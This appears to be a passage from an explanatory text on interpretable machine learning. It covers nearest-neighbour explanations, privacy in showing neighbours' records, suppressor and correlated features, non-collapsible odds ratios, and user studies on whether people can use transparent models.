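"Fast" means, for a fixed k, the computing time grows only as a power of the size of the data. "Hard" means the problem is NP-hard or similarly difficult, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of well-known problems for which nobody has a fast method. Under Manhattan distance, finding the nearest counterfactual is hard even with k = 1 and a single stored case in each class.

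The fast check for k = 1 is simple with Manhattan distance or yes-or-no features. It tests whether a set of features is a sufficient reason by keeping the applicant's values for those features and copying the rest from a stored case of the opposite class, once for each such case. The set is sufficient if every resulting hybrid gets the same decision as the applicant. To find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features, one can start with all the features and try removing each in turn, leaving it out only if the remaining set still passes.

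This reason may not be the smallest, though. Suppose a bank has stored all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features and has lent only to people with proof of income and either a guarantor or a deposit. The bank refuses an applicant with none of these. The missing proof of income is a sufficient reason on its own, but if the program drops that feature first, it ends up with a two-feature reason, the missing guarantor and deposit. For a linear classifier such as naive Bayes, the program can find the smallest reason by sorting the features. For k-NN, finding it is hard even at k = 1, because the stored cases can encode any network of nodes and links so that the smallest reason corresponds to the smallest set of nodes touching every link. Finding that set is a well-known hard problem.

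The method for Euclidean distance, though classed as fast, can be slow in practice because it checks combinations of stored cases that could form the winning vote. With 500 cases in each class, it has 500 combinations to check at k = 1 but about 2.6 trillion at k = 5. Barceló and colleagues show that this rapid growth with k is probably unavoidable for counterfactuals.

A hard problem can still be manageable at moderate sizes, since hardness describes how solving time grows in the worst cases. Barceló and colleagues expressed the search for counterfactuals as constraints and ran general-purpose solvers on them. They computed explanations in under two minutes on a laptop for k = 1, with hundreds of features and around a thousand stored cases. Their experiments don't cover larger values of k, which many applications use. They also point to research on deleting redundant stored cases, which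 would speed up the search and make the whole model shorter to read.

The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance formula twice, because the formula selects the neighbours that vote and also determines which change is smallest. If the bank's formula gives age an unreasonable weight relative to income, the explanation has the same flaw.

### Neighbours in a learned space

Analysts can train a neural network to turn each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of choosing a distance by hand. Similar cases should have embeddings that are close together. Search systems that fetch documents for language models work this way. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives a common range of 768 to 3,072 numbers per text and uses random data to show how the gap between the best and second-best match shrinks at such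 sizes. Trained embeddings are not random, so they may do better, for the same reason that clustered data do.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, apply the idea to tables. They start from TabICL, a tabular foundation model. This is a network trained in advance on many artificial tables, so that it can classify the rows of a new table without further training. Its last step is normally another opaque network. Their version, KernelICL, replaces that step with a weighted vote over the training rows:

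p = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here yᵢ is the label of row i (0 or 1), and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A row's weight depends on how similar its embedding is to that of the new case. In one variant, the k nearest rows share the vote equally, as in ordinary k-NN. In another, every row votes, and its weight falls smoothly with distance. The network also has to embed stored and new rows in the same way, so that identical rows get the same embedding. Otherwise the distance between a stored row and a new one would be a poor measure of their similarity.

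KernelICL's readable vote reduced accuracy very little. On 55 datasets, its three variants had an average accuracy of 82.8 to 82.9 per cent, compared with 82.9 for a model with the same training but an opaque last step. The original TabICL scored 83.1, or 83.3 when it averaged 32 runs.

But a vote by hundreds of rows isn't easy to read. Miftachov and colleagues measure this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of rows that effectively vote:

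perplexity = exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ)

Five equal weights give a perplexity of 5, while weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 2.8. With the smooth weights tuned for accuracy, the average perplexity was 29 per cent of the training rows, or 290 people in a table of 1,000. For the k-NN variant, it was 12 per cent. Fixing k at 5 shortened the list of neighbours and reduced the average perplexity to 0.28 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy from 82.8 to 81.3 per cent.

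The larger gap in the explanation is that it doesn't show why those rows were near. For 154 patients from a diabetes dataset, with k = 5, Miftachov and colleagues measured how much the neighbours differed from the patient on each feature, relative to the average feature. For blood glucose, a main risk factor, the figure was 1.21 with ordinary k-NN and 0.59 with KernelICL. For body mass index it fell from 1.17 to 0.81, while for skin thickness it rose from 0.71 to 1.18. KernelICL was also more accurate, at 75.3 against 68.8 per cent. These results suggest that the network had learned to compare patients mainly on features that matter medically. The same measurement is a good check for any k-NN model, but it is an average over patients and can't show why a particular patient got particular neighbours.

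The weights don't capture all of a training row's influence either. In ordinary k-NN with a fixed distance, deleting a case that isn't among the neighbours doesn't change the prediction. KernelICL computes its embeddings from the whole labelled table, so deleting a row with no vote can still change the other rows' embeddings and the prediction. Billa and colleagues argue in favour of k-NN that the neighbours fully determine the prediction, but this isn't true of KernelICL. Like a linear probe, KernelICL has a readable last step with unreadable inputs. A reader can check the final sum but not the reasons for the weights in it, so the whole model is not a glass box.

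### Showing other people's records

A neighbour's record usually describes a real person, so showing it can reveal private information. If the bank justifies a refusal by showing B's record, the applicant learns that a 65-year-old who earned €30,500 defaulted on a loan. Removing B's name may not hide B's identity, because age and income could identify B in a small town, and each additional feature makes identification easier.

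Hiding the record but showing the exact distance doesn't protect B either. Suppose someone submits three invented applications, with income measured in thousands:

- aged 64, earning €30,000
- aged 66, earning €30,000
- aged 64, earning €31,000

Suppose all three applicants are told that the nearest case defaulted and is 1.118 away. If it is the same case each time, that person must be 65 and earn €30,500, because no other point is equally far from all three applications. With more features, locating the person takes more applications, generally one more than the number of features.

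The bank could round the values or show an average of several neighbours, but then the applicant can't check the distances. It could also give the applicant a counterfactual or a sufficient reason, since neither has to include anyone else's record, and let an auditor bound by confidentiality check the neighbours.

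## Checking what a weight says about the data

A person can read every sign, odds ratio and contribution in a logistic regression correctly and still be wrong about the borrowers or patients in the data. Training sets the weights jointly to give the best predictions, so a feature's weight depends on its overlap with other features, on whether it helps to remove noise from them, and on which features the analyst left out. Even when a weight reflects a real association, the feature may not cause the outcome.

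### Correlated features

Suppose the bank buys the number of missed payments from two credit agencies, and the two files always agree. In the loan model, missed payments had a weight of 0.8. Any pair of weights that adds up to 0.8 then gives the same predictions, and only a penalty on large weights can favour one pair over another. Ridge charges for the sum of the squared weights, and lasso charges for the sum of their sizes, ignoring the signs:

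| Weights on the two files | Total | Ridge charge | Lasso charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 2.0 and −1.2 | 0.8 | 5.44 | 3.2 |

Someone who read the weights 2.0 and −1.2 separately would conclude that missed payments in the second file make a borrower safer. A ridge penalty avoids this by splitting the weight equally between the two columns. The penalty for the equal split is half that for a single column with the same total weight, so the model relies slightly more on missed payments than if the bank had entered them once.

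When features are exact copies, the lasso penalty is the same however the weight is split among them, as long as no share is negative, so the result depends on the software. With two near copies, lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. A feature with zero weight may therefore be as closely related to default as the one that stayed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, recommend the elastic net for finding relevant genes, because it combines the lasso and ridge penalties and spreads the weight among correlated features.

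The three pairs give different predictions when the files disagree. For the applicant in the loan example, everything except missed payments contributes a total of −2.7. If the first file shows two missed payments and the second shows three, the three versions of the model give default probabilities of 25, 33 and 9 per cent.

Resampling shows how much of a split is arbitrary. The analyst draws new samples from the training data, with replacement, and refits the model on each. When two columns are near copies, their weights swing in opposite directions from sample to sample while their sum hardly moves. In linear regression with standardised features, and roughly in logistic regression too, the standard errors are

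each weight: s / √(1 − ρ²)

their sum: s × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the columns and s is the standard error each weight would have if they were uncorrelated. With s = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, each weight has a standard error of 0.32, but their sum has one of only 0.10. If both true weights were 0.4, about one sample in ten would give the first column a negative weight.

Ridge can split the weight almost equally between two correlated columns in every sample, so stable weights in a ridge model are weak evidence that both columns matter. The analyst should also check the correlations.

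*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if one sample puts the first credit file ahead and another puts the second ahead, a ranking that follows the model will change between samples. A fixed ranking will be wrong for some models, and a ranking that avoids both problems has to leave the files tied. It is better to read the two files as a group. Missed payments then have a combined weight of 0.8, and how that weight is divided between the two agencies means nothing.

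### Features that only remove noise

A feature can get a large weight even if it has no association with the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so whether a reading is unusual depends on the patient's age, and the model has to use both.

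Suppose, using invented numbers, that healthy people have a blood pressure of 90 plus half their age, and that the disease adds 10 and is equally common at every age. A reading of 120 is then normal for a 60-year-old but a sign of disease in a 40-year-old. The best model subtracts half the patient's age from the reading, so age gets a negative weight. The weight correctly implies that among patients with the same blood pressure, older ones are less likely to be ill, but it would be wrong to conclude that older people in general are at lower risk.

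Age is a suppressor here: a feature unrelated to the outcome that improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. The simplest example that Haufe and colleagues give is

X₁ = Y − X₂

where Y is the class and X₂ is independent of it. Adding X₂ to both sides gives Y = X₁ + X₂, so the best linear model gives both features the same weight. Four equally common cases show how this works:

| Class Y | X₂ | X₁ = Y − X₂ | X₁ + X₂ |
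|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

X₂ is useless alone, because it is 3 in half of each class and −3 in the other half. A cut-off on X₁ alone gets at most three of the four cases right, while a cut-off on the sum gets all four right.

In real data the noise rarely cancels completely. Haufe and colleagues therefore also consider a case where X₁ is the class (1 or −1, equally often) plus noise, and X₂ is only noise. The two noises follow bell curves with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and have a correlation of c. The best weights follow in three steps:

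1. The best linear guess of the noise in X₁, given X₂, is c × (s₁/s₂) × X₂. This is the ordinary regression slope times X₂.
2. Subtracting the guess from X₁ leaves the class plus a smaller noise, whose variance is s₁²(1 − c²). Any other multiple of X₂ would leave more noise.
3. The best model is therefore proportional to X₁ − c(s₁/s₂)X₂, and the weight of X₂ divided by the weight of X₁ is −c × s₁/s₂.

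With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this ratio is −0.8 × 0.894/0.707 = −1.01. The feature with no information about the class gets slightly more weight than the one that has some. The weight is still useful, because accuracy rises from 87 per cent with X₁ alone to 97 per cent with both features.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the same ratio from a general formula for the best linear classifier. They also give values for which the suppressor's weight is about twice as large as the informative feature's. Keeping only the features with the largest weights therefore doesn't help. Lasso may not help either, because it will keep a suppressor that improves the predictions enough.

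Naive Bayes would give X₂ a weight of zero, because a feature's weight depends on the gap between its two class means, and X₂ has the same mean in both classes. Treating each feature separately makes the weights easier to interpret as facts about the data, but the classifier would be right only 87 per cent of the time, losing the ten percentage points of accuracy that X₂ adds as a suppressor.

### The pattern correction

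Brain researchers met this problem early, because they often train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors. The first sensor's correlation with the experimental condition is 0.83 and the second's is only 0.04, yet the best classifier gives the second twice the weight of the first. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

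Their remedy is to calculate, for each feature, what they call an activation pattern. For a classifier with one output, it is proportional to

pattern of feature j = covariance of xⱼ with the model's output

The output here is the log-odds, before conversion to a probability. The analyst runs the model on the training cases and measures how each feature varies with the result. In the example X₁ = Y − X₂, the output is Y, which is independent of X₂, so X₂ has a pattern of zero. In the noisier example, if X₁ has a weight of 1, the covariance of X₂ with the output is

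c × s₁ × s₂ − c × (s₁/s₂) × s₂² = 0

The pattern of X₁ is 1 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.288. The formula in Wilming and colleagues gives 0.288, apparently because it leaves out the variation between the classes. Age also has a pattern of zero in the blood pressure model, because the output depends only on whether the patient is ill.

The pattern also solves the problem of the two credit files. All three pairs of weights produce the same output, so both files have the same pattern whichever pair the bank uses. But a feature with a weight of zero can therefore have a large pattern. Patterns supplement the weights rather than replace them, because nobody can recompute a decision from patterns.

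A simpler check would be to measure each feature's covariance with the label instead of with the model's output. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, argue against this because the label reflects the task and not the model's behaviour. The difference matters when the model is imperfect. Suppose a penalty shrinks the weight on age from −0.5 to −0.3 while the weight on blood pressure stays at 1. The output now rises with age, so age has a positive pattern even though it still has no association with the disease. This is a useful warning that older patients get scores that are too high. Calculating both covariances shows the association in the data and the error in the model.

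Covariances, like weights, depend on units. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of the feature and the output gives a correlation, which is easier to compare across features.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that all measures that assess features one at a time miss information that exists only in combinations. For the loan forms that are wrong when exactly one of two conditions holds, both the box and the name would have a pattern of zero, even in a model that uses a product term to classify every form correctly. A pattern of zero is therefore no reason to delete a feature.

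Another idea is to transform the features before training so that they are no longer correlated. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compares several such transformations on the two-feature noise example, and only one removes the suppressor's influence.

### Does a weight have to describe the data?

Haufe and colleagues use these examples to argue that glass-box models, like post-hoc explanations, can give importance to a feature that has no association with the outcome. This is expected for linear models, since many post-hoc methods return the weights, or the weights times the feature values. Common forms of Shapley values and counterfactuals also include the suppressor. The usual reading of a weight assumes that features are independent. If blood pressure didn't depend on age, a negative weight on age would mean that older people had a lower risk. Haufe and colleagues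 conclude that even a simple model has no single correct interpretation unless the reader knows how the features in its training data are related.

They even question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In the example X₁ = Y − X₂, the model's output is unrelated to X₂. Whether the model uses X₂ depends on what someone changes. Editing only the X₂ entry on a form changes the output, but if X₂ changes in the real person, X₁ changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same.

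One reply is that a weight only has to describe the model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the outcome. They think people who hear that a feature is important usually assume it is statistically related to the outcome. Chen and colleagues compare two kinds of Shapley value and think the right choice between them depends on the purpose. The first is true to the model, and for a linear model it is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. The second is true to the data and also gives credit to correlated features.

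They tested both rankings on a logistic regression that predicts defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. Each applicant could set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the one ranked most important. Following the ranking that was true to the model lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because that ranking measures how far the output moves when a feature is set to its average, but it does show that an applicant who wants a better score should use the ranking that is true to the model.

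In research on genes, the data matter more than the model. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, then trained a lasso model to predict it. They found more of the 40 when they ranked genes by a method that shares credit among correlated features, because lasso had dropped some genes in favour of close substitutes. Sharing credit can also reveal proxies for a feature that the model leaves out. In a model of five-year mortality that didn't include body mass index, the method still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with features that the model did include. An auditor could look for indirect use of race or sex in the same way.

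So the reply is enough for recomputing a decision, finding out how a typing error affected it, or telling applicants what would change their score. But it isn't enough for a scientist who wants to know what is related to a disease, or a doctor who wants to check the model against medical knowledge.

An audit for discrimination needs both kinds of information. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance, or to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another feature. Deleting the weight would be a mistake in the second case. In the blood pressure example, a model without age would give healthy older patients scores that are too high.

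The comparison with post-hoc methods slightly understates the advantage of glass boxes. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model as well as the data, while a weight is at least an exact fact about the model. But this advantage is small when the question is about the data, because an analyst can calculate a pattern from the features and outputs alone, even for a black box.

### Features left out of the model

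Weights also change when the analyst leaves out a feature, even one that is unrelated to all the others. Suppose a clinic studies a risk factor in two equally large groups of patients, and that half of each group has it:

| | Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 20% | 50% | 4 |
| Older patients | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| Everyone | 35% | 65% | 3.45 |

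A logistic regression gives the factor a weight of log 4 = 1.39 if it includes the age group and log 3.45 = 1.24 if it doesn't. The factor is equally common in both age groups, so this difference isn't due to confounding. If 80 per cent of the people with the factor were older and 80 per cent of those without it were younger, the pooled odds ratio would be 8.1, and most of the excess over 4 would reflect age.

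The ratio falls to 3.45 because pooling averages the probabilities, and the odds of an average probability are not the average of the odds. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible. The difference in risk doesn't have this problem, and is 30 percentage points in both groups and in the pooled data.

Both odds ratios are correct. Someone who knows a patient's age group should use 4, while 3.45 compares the whole population with and without the factor. Naive Bayes always gives the pooled figure for a yes-or-no feature, because it counts each feature separately.

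*Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) constructs a case in which a treatment has an odds ratio of 10 for every patient but a pooled odds ratio of about 1.6. The patients differ so much in other characteristics that most are almost certain to have the outcome, or almost certain not to, with or without the treatment. Random assignment and a larger sample wouldn't close the gap between the two ratios.

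The shift in an odds ratio due to noncollapsibility is often tiny in ordinary medical data. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, uses a made-up study of 40,000 people in which 22.5 per cent get a disease. The pooled odds ratio is 2.43, and it rises to 2.50 after adjustment for sex. Pearce considers the problem trivial for rare diseases and important only when the odds are very large in at least some subgroups. A lender whose borrowers seldom default can therefore mostly ignore it, but it can matter in a model of a common outcome with strong predictors.

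Karlson and Jann (2023), in *Marginal Odds Ratios*, quote an approximation for the size of the effect:

pooled log odds ratio ≈ log odds ratio within groups / √(1 + 0.35 × β² × variance of the omitted feature)

Here β is the omitted feature's weight. In the clinic example, β is 1.39 and the variance is 0.25, which gives a pooled odds ratio of 3.6, a little above the true 3.45. The formula also implies that leaving out a predictor unrelated to the other features pulls their weights towards zero. Adding that predictor moves them away from zero, so a weight that grows when an analyst adds a feature doesn't by itself show that the earlier model was confounded.

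To compare models with different features, Karlson and Jann recommend an averaged odds ratio. The analyst predicts everyone's probability as if they all had the factor, predicts it again as if nobody did, averages each set of predictions and calculates the odds ratio from the two averages. They use it to estimate how much a parent's college degree raises a child's chance of getting one, after adjusting for the child's score on an ability test. The averaged odds ratio is 2.5 in both the United States and Denmark, although the ordinary odds ratios, 3.4 in the United States and 2.9 in Denmark, suggest that family background matters more in the United States.

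### Asthma and pneumonia

None of these checks would have caught the asthma problem that Caruana and colleagues described in the pneumonia records. Patients with asthma did die less often, so asthma was not a suppressor, and a pattern calculation would have confirmed its association with survival.

The problem came to light because one of the models was readable. Researchers had trained several kinds of model on the records, including a neural network and a system that learned if-then rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This made no medical sense, but it appeared in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. The neural network was more accurate and had presumably learned the same association, but nobody could see it in the network. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients, since it might also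 have learned other dangerous associations that the rules hadn't revealed.

Someone still had to know how hospitals treat asthma to interpret the weight. Suppose that 6 per cent of patients with asthma die and 12 per cent of those without it do. The odds ratio is 0.47 and the weight is −0.76. The same numbers could arise if asthma protected people from pneumonia, if intensive care saved them, or if people with asthma noticed breathing problems sooner and came to hospital earlier. A column for intensive care might help separate these explanations, but not if every patient with asthma went there, because the records would then contain nobody with asthma who had ordinary care.

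The weight is right for predicting how many patients will die if hospitals carry on as before, but wrong for deciding which patients can wait for care.

Surprise alone is an unreliable test of a weight. The negative weight on age in the blood pressure model looks as odd as the negative weight on asthma, but a doctor who deleted it would make the model worse. Treatment can also distort a weight without making it look strange. If a condition doubled the odds of death and better care reduced the increase to 20 per cent, the weight would still be positive. A doctor would probably accept it, although it greatly understates the danger to an untreated patient.

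### The Table 2 fallacy

Even without hidden treatments, the weights in one model can measure different kinds of causal effect. Suppose the bank adds a column for recent job loss and it gets a weight of 0.3, which is a modest odds ratio of 1.35. Losing a job also leads to missed payments and a lower income, and the model already has columns for those. The weight covers only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through them, so the total effect of job loss could be larger.

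Suppose that losing a job causes one extra missed payment and a €10,000 fall in income, and that all the weights reflect causal effects. The whole effect on the log-odds is then about

0.3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.5

which is an odds ratio of 4.5. The weight on missed payments is different. If missed payments don't affect the other features, their weight of 0.8 may represent their whole effect, and including job loss helps by removing a common cause of missed payments and default.

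Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading all the weights in such a model as effects of the same kind. The name comes from the usual layout of a medical paper, where Table 1 describes the patients and Table 2 lists the adjusted results. Researchers often choose the other features to estimate the effect of one exposure. Even if that choice is right for the exposure, it may be wrong for estimating the effect in every other row of the table.

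Leaving out missed payments and income would bring the weight on job loss closer to its whole effect, but would probably make the predictions worse. A bank that wants both accurate predictions and an estimate of the whole effect may need two models.

### Advice based on weights

Advice to change a feature assumes that changing it will change the outcome as well as the model's prediction. In the flu model, a patient with fever, cough and aches has a 95 per cent predicted probability of flu. If a tablet brings the temperature down, the predicted probability drops to 56 per cent, but the patient still has flu, because lowering a fever doesn't treat the disease that causes it.

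Haufe and colleagues therefore say that counterfactual advice is relevant only for changing the model's output, and that applying it to the real outcome would be irresponsible. Changing the output may be enough for a refused applicant but, as with FICO's debt ratio, not for the lender. Suppose income predicts repayment mainly because well-paid people tend to have secure jobs. The refused applicant who needs another €7,200 of income could get it from a one-off bonus, which would change the decision without making the job more secure. If many applicants did this, the weight on income would no longer suit the applicants.

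Changing one feature in the calculation while holding the others fixed can also mispredict how a real change would affect the score. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, calls this an invalid "what-if" analysis when the feature affects others in the model. Zapata Gonzalez proposes drawing a diagram of which variables cause which, then fitting a readable model that predicts each variable from its direct causes. To estimate the effect of a new job, the bank would first predict the change in income and missed payments, then use those predictions to predict default.

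In Zapata Gonzalez's tests, these models predicted about as well as the usual kind, but they depend on the diagram, and Zapata Gonzalez accepts that nobody can confirm in practice that it is exactly right. Similarly, Haufe and colleagues cite a result showing that finding the smallest real-world change that would alter a decision generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relations, which data alone can't provide.

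### An order of checks

It makes sense to run the checks that need only a computer before those that need knowledge from outside the data.

1. Calculate the correlations between the features, and add up the contributions of any that are close to copies.
2. Refit the model on a few hundred resamples. If a weight often changes sign, don't interpret its direction.
3. For each large weight, calculate the feature's correlation with the model's output and with the label. If both are near zero, look for a suppressor or an interaction.
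4. Before comparing a weight with one from another model, check that the two models have the same features. If they don't, compare averaged predictions.
5. Ask someone who knows where the records came from what happened to these people between the measurement and the outcome. Ask about the plausible weights as well as the strange ones.
6. Before advising anyone to change a feature in order to improve the outcome, look for evidence that the change works, preferably from an experiment.

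## Testing whether people can use a transparent model

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could work through it in reasonable time. Researchers test whether people actually can by asking participants to predict a model's output, notice when it is wrong, or make better decisions with its help.

Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose a clerk types a loan applicant's income as €300,000 instead of €30,000, and the employee checking the model's calculation doesn't notice. The income contribution goes from −1.2 to −12, and if the employee multiplies and adds correctly, they will correctly predict that the model approves the loan. A colleague who has never seen the weights might catch the typing error just by reading the form.

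### Predicting the model's output

People can run a small logistic regression by hand if someone lays out the steps. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 people work through logistic regressions, decision trees and very small neural networks, trained on artificial data with two to five features. For logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for each product and sum, and were given a probability formula they could paste into a search engine. They then predicted the model's yes-or-no answer after one feature changed, with their earlier calculations still in view. Accuracy on the two tasks together fell as the number of operations rose, and people did better with logistic regression and trees than with neural networks.

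Slack and colleagues treat these tasks as a minimum. Their example is a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how a small change in the facts would have altered it. But using the worksheet is much easier than reading a bare list of weights. A yes-or-no answer also depends only on whether the sum is above zero, so nobody has to work out how much the probability changes.

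Dervovic and colleagues removed the worksheet and asked about the size of the change. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners from their own employer, the bank JPMorgan Chase. Forty-six responded, and the analysis covers the 36 who completed the practice examples and answered enough of the questions.

Each of the six test scenarios showed participants the intercept and two weights of two models, A and B, along with the values of the two features and both models' outputs. One feature then changed, and participants had to say whether each model's output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know"). Model B was a logistic regression and model A was a linearised version of it, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

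The direction of the change was mostly easy to work out, since it follows from the sign of the weight. The success rate was still 3 to 16 percentage points higher with the linearised model than with logistic regression (a 95 per cent confidence interval). For the size of the change, it was 23 to 50 points higher. With logistic regression, the most common answer about size was "don't know", and only a few answers were right.

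In the example of Alice and Bob, the same odds ratio raised their risks by different amounts. The linearised version adds 31 percentage points to both risks, taking Alice from 10 to 41 per cent and Bob from 25 to 56. Only Bob crosses the 50 per cent threshold, as before, but each can now work this out with one addition.

The comparison disadvantages logistic regression more than it appears to, because participants didn't know the formula. Multiplying the weight by the change in the feature gives the right answer for the linearised model, but an answer at least four times too large for the logistic regression. Participants had only three practice examples from which to infer the curve. The study therefore shows that weights published without an explanation mislead even specialists. People who knew the formula, or had a calculator that applied it, would probably have done better.

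The participants hardly noticed the difference. When asked which model was easier to use, most chose neither, 13 chose the linearised model and one chose the logistic regression.

### How the linearised model works

The linearised model replaces the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1:

p = 0.5 + log-odds / 5.2, cut off below 0 and above 1

Anyone with a trained logistic regression can approximate its curve with three straight pieces, without the training data, by dividing the intercept and every weight by 5.2 and then adding 0.5 to the intercept. The 5.2 comes from a search for the three-piece curve with the smallest squared distance from the logistic curve. The sloping piece runs from log-odds of −2.6 to +2.6.

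For the loan model, the weights turn into percentage points:

| | Weight in log-odds | Linearised weight | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −1.0 | 30.8 points | | 30.8 |
| Missed payments | 0.8 | +15.4 points each | 2 | +30.8 |
| Income (€1,000) | −0.04 | −0.77 points each | 30 | −23.1 |
| Home owner | −0.5 | −9.6 points | 1 | −9.6 |
| Total | | | | 28.8 |

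The applicant's risk comes out at 29 per cent instead of 25. With a third missed payment it would be 44 per cent instead of 43. The two models never differ by more than about 7 percentage points.

Dervovic and colleagues tested how linearising affects a model's performance on public credit and bankruptcy datasets. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Linearising a logistic regression left the AUC unchanged to three decimals, as expected, because dividing by 5.2 keeps borrowers in the same order, apart from ties at 0 and 1. For two more flexible models, the AUC fell by 0.003. Calibration got slightly worse, with the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies growing by about 0.005 and the largest gap by about 0.03. For the logistic regression, this change wasn't statistically significant.

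These averages don't show the main defect, which is that the linearised model rounds every risk below about 7 per cent to zero and every risk above about 93 per cent to 100 per cent. On loans from LendingClub, the linearised versions of the flexible models gave about 80 per cent of cases a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A lender whose borrowers seldom default needs to distinguish small risks. For the borrower who starts at log-odds of −4, a missed payment more than doubles the risk, but the linearised risk is zero before and after. Dervovic and colleagues suggest stopping the line just short of 0 and 1, or stretching its sloping section, which would worsen the fit.

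A bank with a threshold other than 0.5 would also have to convert it. A logistic threshold of 0.2 corresponds to 0.23 on the linearised scale. If the bank kept 0.2, it would start refusing applicants whose logistic risk is between 17 and 20 per cent. It could avoid these problems by keeping the logistic model for decisions and handing out the linearised weights as a rule of thumb. But the weights would then be a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection to explanations that sometimes disagree with the model would apply.

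### Changing the model's output

Working out how to reverse a decision seems to be harder than predicting it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) explained a neural network's classifications of wines or mushrooms to 340 people, using weights, a small decision tree or a mixture of the two. Participants predicted the network's answer 40 times, then tried 40 times to reverse it by changing one feature. With weights, they predicted 72 per cent of the wines correctly even when the weights were hidden (guessing gives 50 per cent), but reversed the answer for only 44 per cent. With trees, the figures were 64 and 27 per cent.

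Trees did better for mushrooms. With the explanation in view, people predicted 79 per cent correctly from a tree and 66 per cent from weights, perhaps because the effects of mushroom features are less linear. So whether weights or rules are easier to read depends on the data they describe.

Of 24 students interviewed, some multiplied each weight by its feature's value and ignored the small products. Others skipped the arithmetic, remembered only which features counted for or against a class, and checked whether those features had high or low values. This shortcut requires little memory, which may explain why hiding the weights made no significant difference.

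These results are weaker evidence about glass boxes than they seem. The weights only approximated the network, agreeing with it in 90 per cent of the test cases, so a participant could calculate a change correctly and still fail to flip the network's answer. With a real logistic regression, the calculation would be exact. On the other hand, Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension check, so the general public would probably do worse.

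The study also conflicts with Slack and colleagues' finding that larger models are harder to follow. They found that accuracy fell as the number of operations grew, but in this study using six weights instead of three made no significant difference. If people ignore the small products, three extra weights may add little work.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

In the largest test of whether seeing a model's weights helps people catch its errors, those who saw the weights were worse at it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Linear regression predicts the price directly, so there are no odds to convert. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The model used either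 two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment.

The two-feature version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. People who saw these weights predicted the model's output best, while those who saw eight weights did worse than even those who saw none.

Error detection was tested with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced the apartment at $1.5 million.

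| Experiment | People | Change in the design | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

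In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights also made larger errors than people who didn't when estimating the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for about $650,000, and the two-feature model predicted $1.2 million.

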